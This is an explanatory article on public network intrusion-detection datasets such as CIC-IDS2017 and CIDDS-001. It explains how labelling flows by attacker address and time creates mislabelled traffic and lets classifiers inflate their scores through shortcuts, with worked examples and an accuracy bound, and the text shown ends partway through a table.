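# Intrusion-detection datasets labelled by IP address and time: how the labels can inflate measured accuracy

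## What does an intrusion-detection dataset contain, and how is a detector scored on it?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that inspects network traffic and flags suspected attacks. Some systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts have written for known attacks. Most current research uses machine learning instead. A program called a classifier receives many examples of traffic, each marked as an attack or as harmless ("benign"), and learns a rule for telling the two apart. Researchers need such examples both to train the classifier and to test it, and they often get them from public datasets.

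Researchers create many of these datasets by launching scheduled attacks on small test networks. They then label traffic as an attack if it passed between listed addresses during a listed period, without checking what it contained. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising the attacking machine or the hour, while learning little about attacks. How much this contributes to a published score depends on how researchers build and use the data.

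### From packets to a labelled row

The schedule in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists an hour of password guessing for the afternoon of Tuesday 4 July 2017. The attackers used a tool called Patator to try to log in to a web server through SSH, which administrators use to control a machine remotely.

Each attempt travels as packets, small blocks of data with a header that gives the sender's and receiver's addresses. A few packets open the connection, others carry the encrypted login exchange, and a few more close the connection. A recorder attached to the network's main switch copies every packet to a file on disk called a packet capture, usually in PCAP format. Captures are large (the five days of CIC-IDS2017 come to about 51 gigabytes), and many classifiers work from a summary instead.

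That summary is the flow, a record of the packets exchanged in one connection. A program usually builds flows by grouping packets that share five values, called the five-tuple: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025, *Network Intrusion Datasets*). A port is a number that identifies a service or program on a machine. SSH, for example, normally uses port 22.

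The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes the institute's own program for this, CICFlowMeter. The program treats the direction of the first packet as forward. It calculates more than 80 statistics, such as duration, packet counts, packet sizes and the gaps between packets, many of them separately for each direction. A flow under TCP, the protocol SSH uses, normally ends when the two machines close the connection. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no closing signal, so the program ends the flow after a timeout, for example 600 seconds.

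The dataset maker chooses the timeout, which changes what counts as one example. In *Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection*, Martínez, Cambra and colleagues (2026) cut flows at 60 seconds, or sooner after 15 seconds without a packet. A busy ten-minute connection therefore becomes about ten rows in their files.

A row for one of the password-guessing connections might look like this. The addresses, the date and the label follow the institute's schedule, and the other figures are illustrative.

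| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source address | 172.16.0.1 |
| Source port | 52108 |
| Destination address | 192.168.10.50 |
| Destination port | 22 |
| Protocol | TCP |
| Start time | 4 July 2017, 14:09:31 |
| Duration | 2.7 seconds |
| Packets, forward and backward | 14 and 17 |
| Bytes, forward and backward | 1,980 and 2,745 |
| Bytes per second | 1,750 |
| Label | SSH-Patator |

The source address in this row, 172.16.0.1, is the inner address of a firewall that stood between the attacking machine and the server. The attacking machine's address was 205.174.165.73, but the firewall rewrote the addresses on packets passing through it.

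No field in the row records a password guess, either. The flow keeps timing, volume and addresses but leaves out the contents of the packets. This is sensible for many purposes. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that detectors working on flows can handle more traffic and are not hindered by encryption. But a person looking at this row alone could not tell whether it was an attack or an administrator mistyping a password. Only the label marks it as one or the other, and the dataset's makers assigned that label from the schedule and the addresses.

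### Why researchers build testbeds

Traffic recorded on a real company's network is difficult to share because it contains addresses, and often message contents, that belong to real people, although it would otherwise seem the better choice. Owners can strip the contents and scramble the addresses before they share a recording, but then nobody can use it to study a detector that reads contents.

Labelling is the harder problem. Almost anyone can confirm that a photograph shows a cat, but even specialists struggle to establish what a network connection was for. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that different detection tools may give contradictory results on the same data. An infected machine also still produces ordinary traffic alongside the malicious traffic. And a recording from a live network may contain attacks that nobody noticed, so its "benign" labels are uncertain.

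A testbed avoids much of this. It is a controlled network in which scripts, or sometimes people, produce normal activity while researchers run attacks and record the times. The testbed that Martínez and colleagues built at the University of Burgos consists largely of Raspberry Pis, small, cheap computers that stand in for Internet of Things (IoT) devices such as sensors. One machine is always the attacker. For each session, the team started recording during normal traffic, carried out one attack, noted when it began and ended, and stopped recording. They disconnected the network from the internet and kept every machine's address and role the same throughout, so that others could compare and repeat the sessions.

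Of the 89 public datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá examined, 71% rely entirely on emulated normal traffic, meaning real packets generated for the purpose. Only 17% use purely real normal traffic. Emulated traffic is less realistic because simple generators tend to produce monotonous background activity, which makes attacks easier to pick out than they would be in a working office.

Eight datasets come up repeatedly in what follows. The descriptions draw on Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey and on the makers' own accounts.

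| Dataset | Year | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | Five working days in a small office-style testbed, the first without attacks |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | A larger successor on Amazon's cloud, with 420 machines and 30 servers on the victim's side |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Traffic from a commercial attack-simulation platform at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, with nine classes of attack |
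| ToN-IoT | 2019 | Physical and virtual IoT devices at the same university, under attacks that include ransomware |
| CTU-13 | 2011 | Thirteen recordings of real botnet malware (which puts infected machines under remote control) inside a university network |
| CIDDS-001 | 2017 | Four weeks of flows from a virtual small-business network and a server open to the internet |
| Edge-IIoTset | 2021 | A small testbed of IoT and industrial devices, with 14 kinds of attack |
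| CyberFlowIoT-GICAP | 2026 | The Burgos testbed described above, with nine attack scenarios |

### Training data, test data and the random split

Researchers divide the dataset into training data and test data, because a classifier could have memorised the rows it trained on. The classifier learns its rule from the training data. The researchers then hide the labels of the test data, have the classifier predict them, and count the correct predictions.

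Researchers usually divide a dataset with a random split, which assigns each flow to the training set or the test set by chance. Tripathy and Behera (2025), in *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System*, describe a split of CIC-IDS2017 with 70% of the flows for training and 30% for testing. An 80/20 split is also common. Other splits keep all the flows from a recording or a day in the same set.

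### Why accuracy misleads

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of all test flows that the classifier labels correctly. It works badly when attacks are rare. Take a test set of 10,000 benign flows and 100 attacks, and a detector that catches 99% of the attacks while raising a false alarm on 1% of the benign flows. Goldschmidt and Chudá use these rates to illustrate the problem of false alarms. Written out as a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against the detector's verdicts, the result is:

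| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99 | 1 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 |

The detector classifies 9,999 of 10,100 flows correctly, an accuracy of 99.00%. A program that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 99.01%, because it would be right about all 10,000 benign flows, even though it would miss all 100 attacks.

Three other scores bring out the difference:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector finds, here 99 of 100, or 99%.
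- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 99 of 199, or 49.7%. An analyst who follows up every alarm wastes about half of the effort.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 66.2%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with excellent recall.

The program that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero and, by the usual convention, an F1 of zero.

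One can also calculate F1 for the benign class, treating "benign" as the thing to find. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The working detector has an F1 of 66.2% on attacks and 99.5% on benign flows, so its macro-F1 is 82.9%, compared with 49.8% for the silent program.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) studies CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset in which 79.49% of the 3,617,388 flows are benign. A program that calls every flow benign would be 79.49% accurate, so Roy and Minu chose macro-F1 as their main score.

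Macro-F1 over two classes can still hide a failure to detect a rare attack, because it pools every kind of attack into one class. In CIC-IDS2017, by Tripathy and Behera's count, 557,646 of 2,830,743 flows are attacks. Hulk, a denial-of-service tool that floods a web server with requests, accounts for 231,073 of them. Heartbleed, an attack that reads secrets out of a server's memory, accounts for 11. A detector that missed every Heartbleed flow would lose about 0.002 percentage points of overall recall, too little to notice in the headline score. Reporting recall separately for each attack helps, but the rarest attacks have too few test flows for a precise estimate. An 80/20 split puts about two Heartbleed flows in the test data, and with two flows recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

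### Shortcuts

Scores of this kind measure only how often the classifier is right on the test data, not why it is right.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule a shortcut if it does well on a standard benchmark but fails when conditions change. In one of their examples, a classifier trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that one hospital's staff placed in the picture. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could predict the disease reasonably well from the hospital alone.

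A random split could not have exposed this shortcut. If the token marks one hospital's scans in the training data, it marks them in the test data too, and the rule keeps working. A random split does catch overfitting, where a classifier learns quirks of individual training examples and then does badly on the test data. Geirhos and colleagues argue that telling a shortcut from the rule the researchers intended requires test data that differ systematically from the training data. Collecting more of the same data does not help much, since even very large datasets usually contain patterns that allow shortcuts.

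They wrote about deep neural networks. Many intrusion detectors are collections of decision trees, but the argument still applies because it depends on what a detector can learn from the data and what the test can detect. In intrusion data, a shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has no lasting connection with how attacks behave.

### The datasets and scores in current research

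These problems are current because researchers still use the datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 45 papers on network intrusion detection from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset. 29% of the papers used it, and most of those used the original version, which has known errors. CTU-13 and UNSW-NB15 were also among the most used. Reddy and Kumar (2026), in *A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection*, still describe CIC-IDS2017 as very popular, and *Timestamp-Aware Spatio-Temporal Graph Contrastive Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses both UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT.

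Roy and Minu say that recent papers often report near-perfect results. Reddy and Kumar's review lists accuracies of 99.72% and 99.80%, though on datasets other than the eight above. The 99.72% was on NSL-KDD, which is based on traffic recorded in 1998.

*Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (Jeet, Karn and Kumar, 2026) combines a neural network for sequences with a mathematical description of the shape of the data. The method obtained an F1 of 1.000 on a random 80/20 split of 50,000 flows sampled from CIC-IDS2017. The breakdown by type of attack covers 798 windows of 50 flows each, but only six contain password guessing and one contains botnet or infiltration traffic, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the method detects those attacks.

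The neural network without the shape description also scored 1.000, and so did a support vector machine, a standard method that is decades old. When an off-the-shelf classifier makes no measurable mistakes, the benchmark cannot show whether the new method is any better at finding attacks. These attacks may be easy to recognise, or something else in the data may identify them, and an F1 of 1.000 is consistent with either explanation.

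## How are labels assigned from addresses and times, and which come out wrong?

The script that turns an attack schedule into labels follows a rule called address-and-time labelling, which has four steps:

1. While the traffic is being recorded, researchers keep an attack log. Each entry gives the attacker's address, the target's address, a start time, an end time and the name of the attack.
2. After the recording, a program such as CICFlowMeter turns the packets into flows.
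3. For each flow, the script searches the log for an entry with the same two addresses and a period that includes the flow's start time.
4. If there is such an entry, the script gives the flow the name of the attack. If there is none, it writes "benign".

The last step relies on the assumptions that all traffic between the two machines during the listed period was part of the attack and that no other traffic on the network was. When the first assumption is wrong, harmless or empty flows are labelled as attacks, and when the second is wrong, real attacks are labelled "benign".

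The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity says the labels in CIC-IDS2017 are based on timestamps, addresses, ports and protocols. For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen obtained labelling code and rebuilt the labels from the raw packets. They found that the labelling rule used only the two addresses and the time window, and that nobody had checked whether the matching flows contained anything malicious.

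### An hour of password guessing, flow by flow

The first attack in the CIC-IDS2017 schedule ran from 9:20 to 10:20 a.m. on Tuesday 4 July 2017. The tool was Patator again, this time guessing passwords for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol that normally uses port 21. The attack came from 205.174.165.73, a machine running Kali, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools, and targeted the web server at 192.168.10.50.

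A script that searched the flows for 205.174.165.73 would miss this attack completely, because the firewall rewrote that address, as it did for the SSH attack. The institute publishes the whole path, so anyone rebuilding the labels can look for the firewall's inner address, 172.16.0.1, instead. Here is how the rule treats four invented flows from that morning, all of them to port 21 on the web server:

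| Start time | Source address | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31:07 | 172.16.0.1 | Patator tried a password | FTP-Patator |
| 9:31:09 | 192.168.10.12 | An office machine fetched a file | Benign |
| 9:44:50 | 172.16.0.1 | A connection opened and closed without carrying any data | FTP-Patator |
| 10:20:40 | 172.16.0.1 | Patator tried one more password, after the listed end time | Benign |

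The first two labels are right. The third is doubtful, since no password guess took place in that connection, and the fourth is wrong.

Late or early flows are a practical problem because the published times are only approximate. Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the times before they could reproduce the dataset's labels. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, also replaced the institute's times with new ones taken from the packets. A small error matters most for a short attack. The schedule lists SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form, from 10:40 to 10:42 on the Thursday morning, so a window that is one minute off misses half of the attack.

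### Four attacking machines behind one address

On the Friday afternoon, three Windows machines at 205.174.165.69, .70 and .71 flooded the same web server with requests in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send traffic at once. Their packets passed through the same firewall as the Kali machine's, and it rewrote their addresses in the same way. All four machines appear in the recorded flows as 172.16.0.1, so the DDoS attack seems to come from a single source.

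The Friday port scan, in which Kali probed the web server for open ports, ended at 15:29 according to the schedule. The DDoS attack began at 15:56. Both sets of flows run from 172.16.0.1 to 192.168.10.50, so the labelling rule distinguishes them only by time. The source address alone largely separates attacks from benign traffic, which is why this labelling method encourages the shortcuts described in the next section.

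The botnet and Infiltration attacks did not follow this pattern. For these, the schedule lists Kali's own address and no translation. The victim's machine is already under the attacker's control and opens the connection itself, as Engelen and colleagues explain, so the victim appears as the source. A rule that matches the attacker's address only in the source column would miss those flows.

The schedule also contains what looks like a typing error. For Heartbleed, it gives the firewall's inner address as 172.16.0.11 on the way in and 172.16.0.1 on the way back. A script that used the first address would probably have missed all 11 Heartbleed flows.

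### Leaving some flows undecided

CIDDS-001, from Coburg University of Applied Sciences in Germany, includes traffic from a network open to the outside world, which affects how labels can be assigned from addresses and times. *Technical Report CIDDS-001 data set* (Ring, Wunderlich and Grüdl, 2017) describes two separate labelling procedures.

Most of the traffic comes from a virtual office network built with OpenStack, a program for running virtual machines. The team launched 70 attacks there and logged their source addresses, start times and end times. It labelled the matching flows as attack traffic and everything else as normal. A flow in this dataset covers one direction only, so flows sent by the attacking machine are labelled "attacker" and the replies are labelled "victim". Each attack also has its own number, so a user can gather all of its flows.

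The team also put a real server on the internet, where strangers could reach it. For this server it used four rules in order:

- Traffic to or from the virtual office is normal.
- Traffic to or from three attack machines that the team controlled is attack traffic, labelled "attacker" or "victim".
- Other traffic to ports 80 and 443, the web ports, is "unknown", because it could come from an ordinary visitor or an intruder.
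- Everything left over is "suspicious", because the server offered the public no other service.

Ring, Wunderlich and colleagues, in *Flow-based benchmark data sets for intrusion detection*, give the resulting counts:

| Label | Virtual office | Internet server |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.66% | 20.00% |
| Attacker or victim | 10.34% | 3.15% |
| Suspicious | 0% | 65.24% |
| Unknown | 0% | 11.61% |
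| Total flows | 31,287,934 | 671,241 |

More than three quarters of the flows at the internet server thus have no definite label. The simpler CIC-IDS2017 rule would have labelled them all benign, including 337,427 flows to port 22 that the team identified as SSH login attempts from outside. Even the "suspicious" label is based on the port, since nobody inspected what these connections carried. The virtual office has no doubtful labels because the team controlled the machines there, but that does not mean anyone confirmed what each flow contained.

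A researcher who wants a definite label for every flow has to drop the "suspicious" and "unknown" flows, which are the ones that contain attacks by real outsiders.

### Attack labels on empty connections

Even when researchers control the machines, a flow that matches an attack's addresses and times may not contain an attack. Engelen and colleagues went through CIC-IDS2017 by hand and found many connections in which the attacker sent no data. Every attack in the dataset except the port scan needs an open TCP connection and data sent through it. For example, an attacker cannot submit a password guess to a web server without sending data.

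The empty flows have different causes. In the classes for web password guessing and cross-site scripting (XSS), which plants code to run in other visitors' browsers, a few connections carried nearly all the attempts and the rest were empty. In the botnet class, infected machines tried to connect to the computer that controlled them, and it refused two out of three attempts. Some of the denial-of-service attacks had already brought the server down, so it could not accept the next connection.

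Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows with the attack's name followed by "Attempted", as in "Bot - Attempted". They applied this payload filter to every attack class except the port scan, which works without sending any content.

Engelen and colleagues had already repaired a separate fault in how CICFlowMeter built flows. When two machines close a TCP connection, each sends a packet marked FIN to show that it has finished. The program ended the flow at the first FIN, so the last few packets became a second flow, which they call a TCP appendix. Appendices made up 25.9% of the dataset. They usually had the same label as the connection they came from, although they contained only closing packets. The program also failed to end a flow at a reset (RST), the packet that refuses a connection or breaks it off.

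The table shows how many flows each class had at each stage. The "original" column is the team's reconstruction, which differs from the published files by a few flows.

| Class | Original | After repairing the flows | After the payload filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-Patator | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| Web Brute Force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Web XSS | 652 | 679 | 27 |
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
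| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |
| DoS Slowloris | 5,791 | 5,707 | 4,001 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | 95,123 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 159,023 |

The two corrections affected different classes. Repairing the flows halved the number in FTP-Patator, because most of its connections had been counted twice, and the payload filter then removed only 11 more. The filter removed 89% of the flows from Web Brute Force and 96% from XSS. Across all classes it moved 9,103 flows, about 2% of the attack flows, so an average over the whole dataset would hardly show the change, even though some classes had consisted mostly of connections without an attack.

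Whether an attempted flow is a label error depends on what the label is for. The attack tool opened those connections, so the original label is right about who caused them. Engelen and colleagues assume a detector that examines each flow on its own. Such a detector cannot link an empty connection to a larger campaign, so it seems unfair to count a missed one as its error. But a security team would want to know about an office computer that keeps contacting a botnet controller, even if the controller refuses most of the connections. A detector that examines many flows together could use those failures as evidence. Giving attempted flows a separate label lets users of the dataset decide whether to count them as attacks.

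### How the corrections changed the scores

Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on each of the three versions. They used a 75/25 split and counted the attempted flows as benign. These are the F1 scores for some of the classes:

| Class | Original | After repairing the flows | After the payload filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
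| Web Brute Force | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Web XSS | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Infiltration | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Port scan | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 every time. The XSS and Infiltration scores are very uncertain because only 27 XSS flows and 32 Infiltration flows were left at the end, and the test set contained a quarter of each, or about seven XSS flows and eight Infiltration flows.

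Repairing the flows lowered the Bot score from 0.60 to 0.53, and the payload filter then raised it to 0.99. The overall rise may surprise readers who expect bad labels to inflate a detector's score.

Before the filter, about two thirds of the Bot flows were refused connections, in which an infected machine requested a connection and received a reset. The random forest learned to treat resets as a sign of Bot traffic, so it was detecting failed connections instead of botnet activity. Resets are a poor sign of Bot traffic because a harmless program can have its connection refused too, and the resulting flow can look much the same. On the original data, the random forest found only 45% of the Bot flows.

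Once the refused connections counted as benign, all failed connections had the same label, whoever had caused them. The 738 remaining Bot flows carried communication with the controller, and the classifier found 99% of them without a measurable number of false alarms. The absence of a reset was now an important sign of a bot, whereas under the earlier labels a reset had pointed towards an attack.

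The filter changed the test labels as well as the training labels and removed the most confusing flows from the Bot class, leaving about 185 Bot flows for testing. The 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the detector improved at the original task. The result does show that wrong or doubtful labels can make a dataset look harder than it is.

The drop from 0.60 to 0.53 shows the opposite effect. For the classes that got worse after the repair, Engelen and colleagues concluded that the appendices had been easier to classify than the real attack flows. The random forest could identify which attack an appendix came from using features such as header length and the number of forward packets, which depended on the attack tool and were unrelated to the harm it did. Each recognised appendix counted as a detected attack, which raised the classifier's scores on the original data. The port scan's fall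 from 0.99 to 0.97 fits the same explanation.

For Slowhttptest, the score hardly changed although the filter removed two thirds of the flows. The classifier still improved in a way the score didn't reflect, because it began to use the gaps between packets, a sensible feature for detecting an attack that sends a web request in slow fragments.

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found another case in which failed connections lowered a score. They retested LUCID, a neural network for detecting DDoS attacks, on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. It was 99.7% accurate, and most of its mistakes were on connections that had never opened properly. When they removed those connections, a random forest using far fewer features made no mistakes. They argue that a near-perfect score can mislead more than a perfect one, because the few remaining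 errors make the task look difficult enough to need a complicated model.

### Background traffic labelled as attacks

An attacking machine also generates ordinary traffic, such as name lookups, update checks and announcements of its presence on the network. If the script checks only the machine's address and the time, it labels this traffic as attacks too.

Flood and colleagues looked for such cases in seven datasets, covering more than 65 types of attack. They grouped flows that had the same destination port and nearly the same number of bytes in each direction. They then picked a random flow from each group, found its packets in the raw recording, and checked whether the label described what the packets were doing.

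ToN-IoT consistently mislabels DNS traffic as malicious. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses. Among the flows that worked properly, DNS requests make up 55% of the denial-of-service class and 28% of the XSS class. A detector that correctly ignored all these requests would have a recall of at most 45% on the working flows labelled denial-of-service. Flagging them all would raise its recall but make it of little use on a network where every machine looks up names all day.

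Other datasets contain similar flows. The Generic class in UNSW-NB15 consists mostly of DNS traffic, and the Shellcode class overlaps heavily with the benign class because of unrelated DNS traffic. In CIC-IDS2017, many of the flows labelled SQL injection are simple requests for a web page. CTU-13 has much more detailed labels, so bad ones are easier to find and discard, but Flood and colleagues still found operating-system updates labelled as malicious adware.

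Flood and colleagues also found whole classes of attacks that had failed, or partly failed, because the target port was closed. Examples are password guessing against FTP in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and the backdoor attack in ToN-IoT. The addresses and times in such a class may be accurate, but its name leads users to think that they are detecting, for example, password guessing, when the data mostly show refused connections. Flood and colleagues accept that detecting failed attacks can be worthwhile, but want those attacks labelled as failed. In the 38 research papers they reviewed, they found no sign that the researchers knew of the problem.

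### Attacks labelled benign

The opposite error, labelling attack traffic as benign, is probably harder to notice, because an unlisted attack sits among hundreds of thousands of benign flows. It tends to happen when an attack has several stages. In the Infiltration class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Flood and colleagues found entire stages labelled as benign. Several benign flows had also been copied into the class, which made the confusion worse.

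CIC-IDS2017 seems to have the same fault. Its schedule describes a two-step infiltration on the Thursday afternoon. The Kali machine first took over a Windows Vista computer inside the office network, and that computer then scanned all the others for open ports. The scan therefore came from 192.168.10.8, the address of an ordinary office machine. Rosay and colleagues found many flows from that afternoon that looked like a port scan but were labelled "benign". The published files contain only 36 flows labelled "Infiltration".

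Rosay and colleagues also found port scans that were not labelled as attacks. Every flow labelled as a port scan came from 172.16.0.1, the firewall's inner address. Other flows came directly from Kali's real address, 205.174.165.73, and looked very similar, with many short connections to many different ports, each ending in a reset, but the dataset labels them benign. One of the dataset's makers told Rosay and colleagues that the labels should take priority wherever they disagree with the website, and that the labelling had used a proprietary package that is not public. Without that package, they could not prove that the labels were wrong, though judging by the packets, they probably were.

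Faults in the recording can also hide an attack. Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes*, report misordered packets, duplicated packets and mislabelled attacks. CICFlowMeter takes a flow's direction from its first packet, so if the server's reply appears in the file before the request, the flow seems to run from the victim to the attacker. A rule that looks for the attacker as the source then misses it. Engelen and colleagues had found that an appendix that timed out could also reverse the flow after it.

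### The corrected releases

Three teams have rebuilt CIC-IDS2017 from the raw packets, and their versions differ.

Engelen and colleagues released theirs in 2021. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and reported many further errors in the labels, attacks, features and documentation. They reconstructed the labelling rules for both datasets, corrected them and published them for the first time. They recommend that every new dataset come with its labelling code, which would have saved three teams from guessing the rules. Some faults were simple. For example, Liu and colleagues' code page instructs users to delete one recording from the folder for Friday 2 March 2018, because it is a stray file of the previous day's traffic and would put duplicate flows into the data.

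Rosay and colleagues wrote a new program to replace CICFlowMeter and used it to build LYCOS-IDS2017, which has 1,837,500 flows, compared with 2,830,743 in the original dataset. Their labels still depend on addresses, ports and times, but they took the times from the packets. They could not separate the Thursday afternoon's benign traffic from the attack with certainty, so they dropped the whole afternoon, and LYCOS-IDS2017 contains no Infiltration traffic.

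Rosay and colleagues then trained seven kinds of classifier on each version, with the same number of flows from each class. The weakest, linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with straight boundaries, improved from 88.10% to 96.59% accuracy. The random forest had little room to improve and went from 99.90% to 99.96%. These gains cannot be credited to the labels alone, because the new program also built the flows differently and corrected errors in how the old one calculated its statistics, and they did not test the changes separately.

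The corrected versions also use different definitions of an attack. LYCOS-IDS2017 has no payload filter, and its Web Brute Force class holds 1,360 flows, compared with 151 in the version by Engelen and colleagues. A recall figure for "Web Brute Force on the corrected CIC-IDS2017" could therefore refer to either set.

Corrections can also introduce new mistakes. In August 2023, Lanvin reported in *Fixes for labelling scripts*, posted on GitHub, that the scripts for the Liu release deleted every row with an empty value before assigning labels. A flow with only one packet has no gaps between packets, so the fields that measure those gaps are correctly left empty. Port scans produce many such flows, and almost half of the port-scan flows had gone unlabelled as a result.

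Lanvin also suggested matching addresses in both directions, to catch the flows that CICFlowMeter had reversed. Engelen confirmed the reversals but preferred to fix them in CICFlowMeter, because a reversed flow with the right label would still have its forward and backward statistics swapped, which could confuse a classifier. Lanvin replied that some port scans begin with what looks like a reply, so the fix could reverse flows that were already correct. Both objections seem sound, and settling a particular case would require looking at the packets.

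Among studies from 2026, there is no single standard version:

- *On the Impact of Entropy-based Features* (2026) uses exactly as many records as the original release contains.
- *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) uses CIC-IDS2017 and acknowledges the documented faults in its traffic and labels.
- *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the original and also the Liu release, which it calls CNS-IDS2017.
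- Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, uses the Liu release.

Zaro relabelled the attempted flows as benign, as the dataset's creators recommended. The benign class therefore includes connections that attack tools opened, and flagging one of them counts as a false alarm. Zaro also removed duplicate flows and any flow whose features appeared elsewhere under a different label, since no detector using those features could classify both correctly. That left 104 web-attack flows, 32 of them for testing, so each missed test flow lowers recall for web attacks by about three percentage points.

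## How can a classifier score well by learning the attacker's address or the hour?

Address-and-time labelling assigns each flow a label based on its IP addresses and start time. A classifier given the same information can reproduce the labels exactly, whatever the packets contained.

Let Z be a flow's addresses and start time. The labelling script is a function r that assigns the flow the label L = r(Z). Let M indicate whether the flow was really malicious, which depends on what happened in the connection. Both L and M are 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. The classifier uses a set of features X, which may include addresses and times as well as behaviour, such as packet counts and the gaps between packets.

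Suppose X reveals Z, either through the address and time columns or through other columns that differ between machines. Then some function of X equals r(Z) for every flow. A classifier that learns this function predicts L without error and without using any information about behaviour. It only needs enough training flows to locate the edges of each attack window, and most attack classes have thousands of them.

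A random split does not expose this shortcut, just as it could not have exposed the hospital shortcut in the X-ray example. The same function r labelled both the training and test flows, so whatever the classifier learned about r still works on the test data.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that if a large share of the attacks come from one region of the network, a detector may learn to recognise that region's addresses instead of attack patterns.

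### An invented example

In an invented example, a network has 1,000 recorded flows. Machine A attacks a server by guessing passwords. During the listed attack window, it sends 100 flows, of which 60 carry a password guess and 40 are empty connections. After the window, it sends 10 more flows, each carrying a guess. The other 890 flows are ordinary traffic from other machines.

The rule labels the 100 flows inside the window as attacks. If only the guesses count as malicious, there are 70 malicious flows. The rule is therefore wrong about 50 flows, because it labels the 40 empty connections as attacks and misses the ten late guesses.

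The table compares three detectors on this traffic. One flags machine A's flows during the window, another flags everything from machine A, and the last flags exactly the 70 password guesses.

| Detector | Flows flagged | Flagged flows labelled as attacks | F1 against the labels | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address and time | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.706 |
| Address alone | 110 | 100 | 0.952 | 0.778 |
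| Behaviour | 70 | 60 | 0.706 | 1.00 |

The behavioural detector makes no real mistakes, but it has the lowest F1 when scored against the labels, so a researcher who chose a detector by F1 would reject it. Its score is low because the 40 empty connections count as missed attacks and the ten late guesses count as false alarms.

The labels also make the address look like a better feature than the password guess during training. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They point out that any shortcut feature must share information with the label, but that useful features do too. In the invented data, address and time together carry 0.47 bits about the label, enough to determine it completely. Whether the flow came from machine A carries 0.42 bits, and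 whether it contained a password guess carries 0.19. Many decision-tree programs choose their splits by mutual information, so they would split on the address before the guess.

The same three detectors can be tested on a second invented network, where a new machine sends 100 password guesses among 900 ordinary flows and every label is correct. Machine A is absent, so the two address-based detectors flag nothing. Their F1 is 0, but their accuracy is still 90% because they classify the ordinary flows correctly. The behavioural detector has an F1 of 1.00.

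The example assumes that the features can distinguish a password guess from an ordinary login, which favours the behavioural detector. Flow statistics often cannot make this distinction, so a real behavioural detector would make mistakes on both networks.

### How much can wrong labels change measured accuracy?

The first network had wrong labels and the second did not, so it might seem that the labels caused the whole failure. A short calculation rules this out. For any detector f and any one population of traffic:

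|P(f = L) − P(f = M)| ≤ P(L ≠ M)

P is the share of flows for which the statement in brackets is true. The left side is the gap between the detector's accuracy measured against the labels and its true accuracy. The right side is the share of wrong labels.

To derive the bound, separate the flows with right labels from those with wrong ones. Where L = M, the detector agrees with the label exactly when it agrees with the truth. These flows add the same amount to both accuracies and cancel out, which leaves:

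P(f = L) − P(f = M) = P(f = L and L ≠ M) − P(f = M and L ≠ M)

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and P(L ≠ M), so they differ by at most P(L ≠ M). The bound also follows from the triangle inequality for classification error (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009, *A theory of learning from different domains*). The rate at which two sets of labels disagree is at most the sum of the rates at which each disagrees with any third set.

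On the first invented network, 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, so the two accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points:

| Detector | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against the truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
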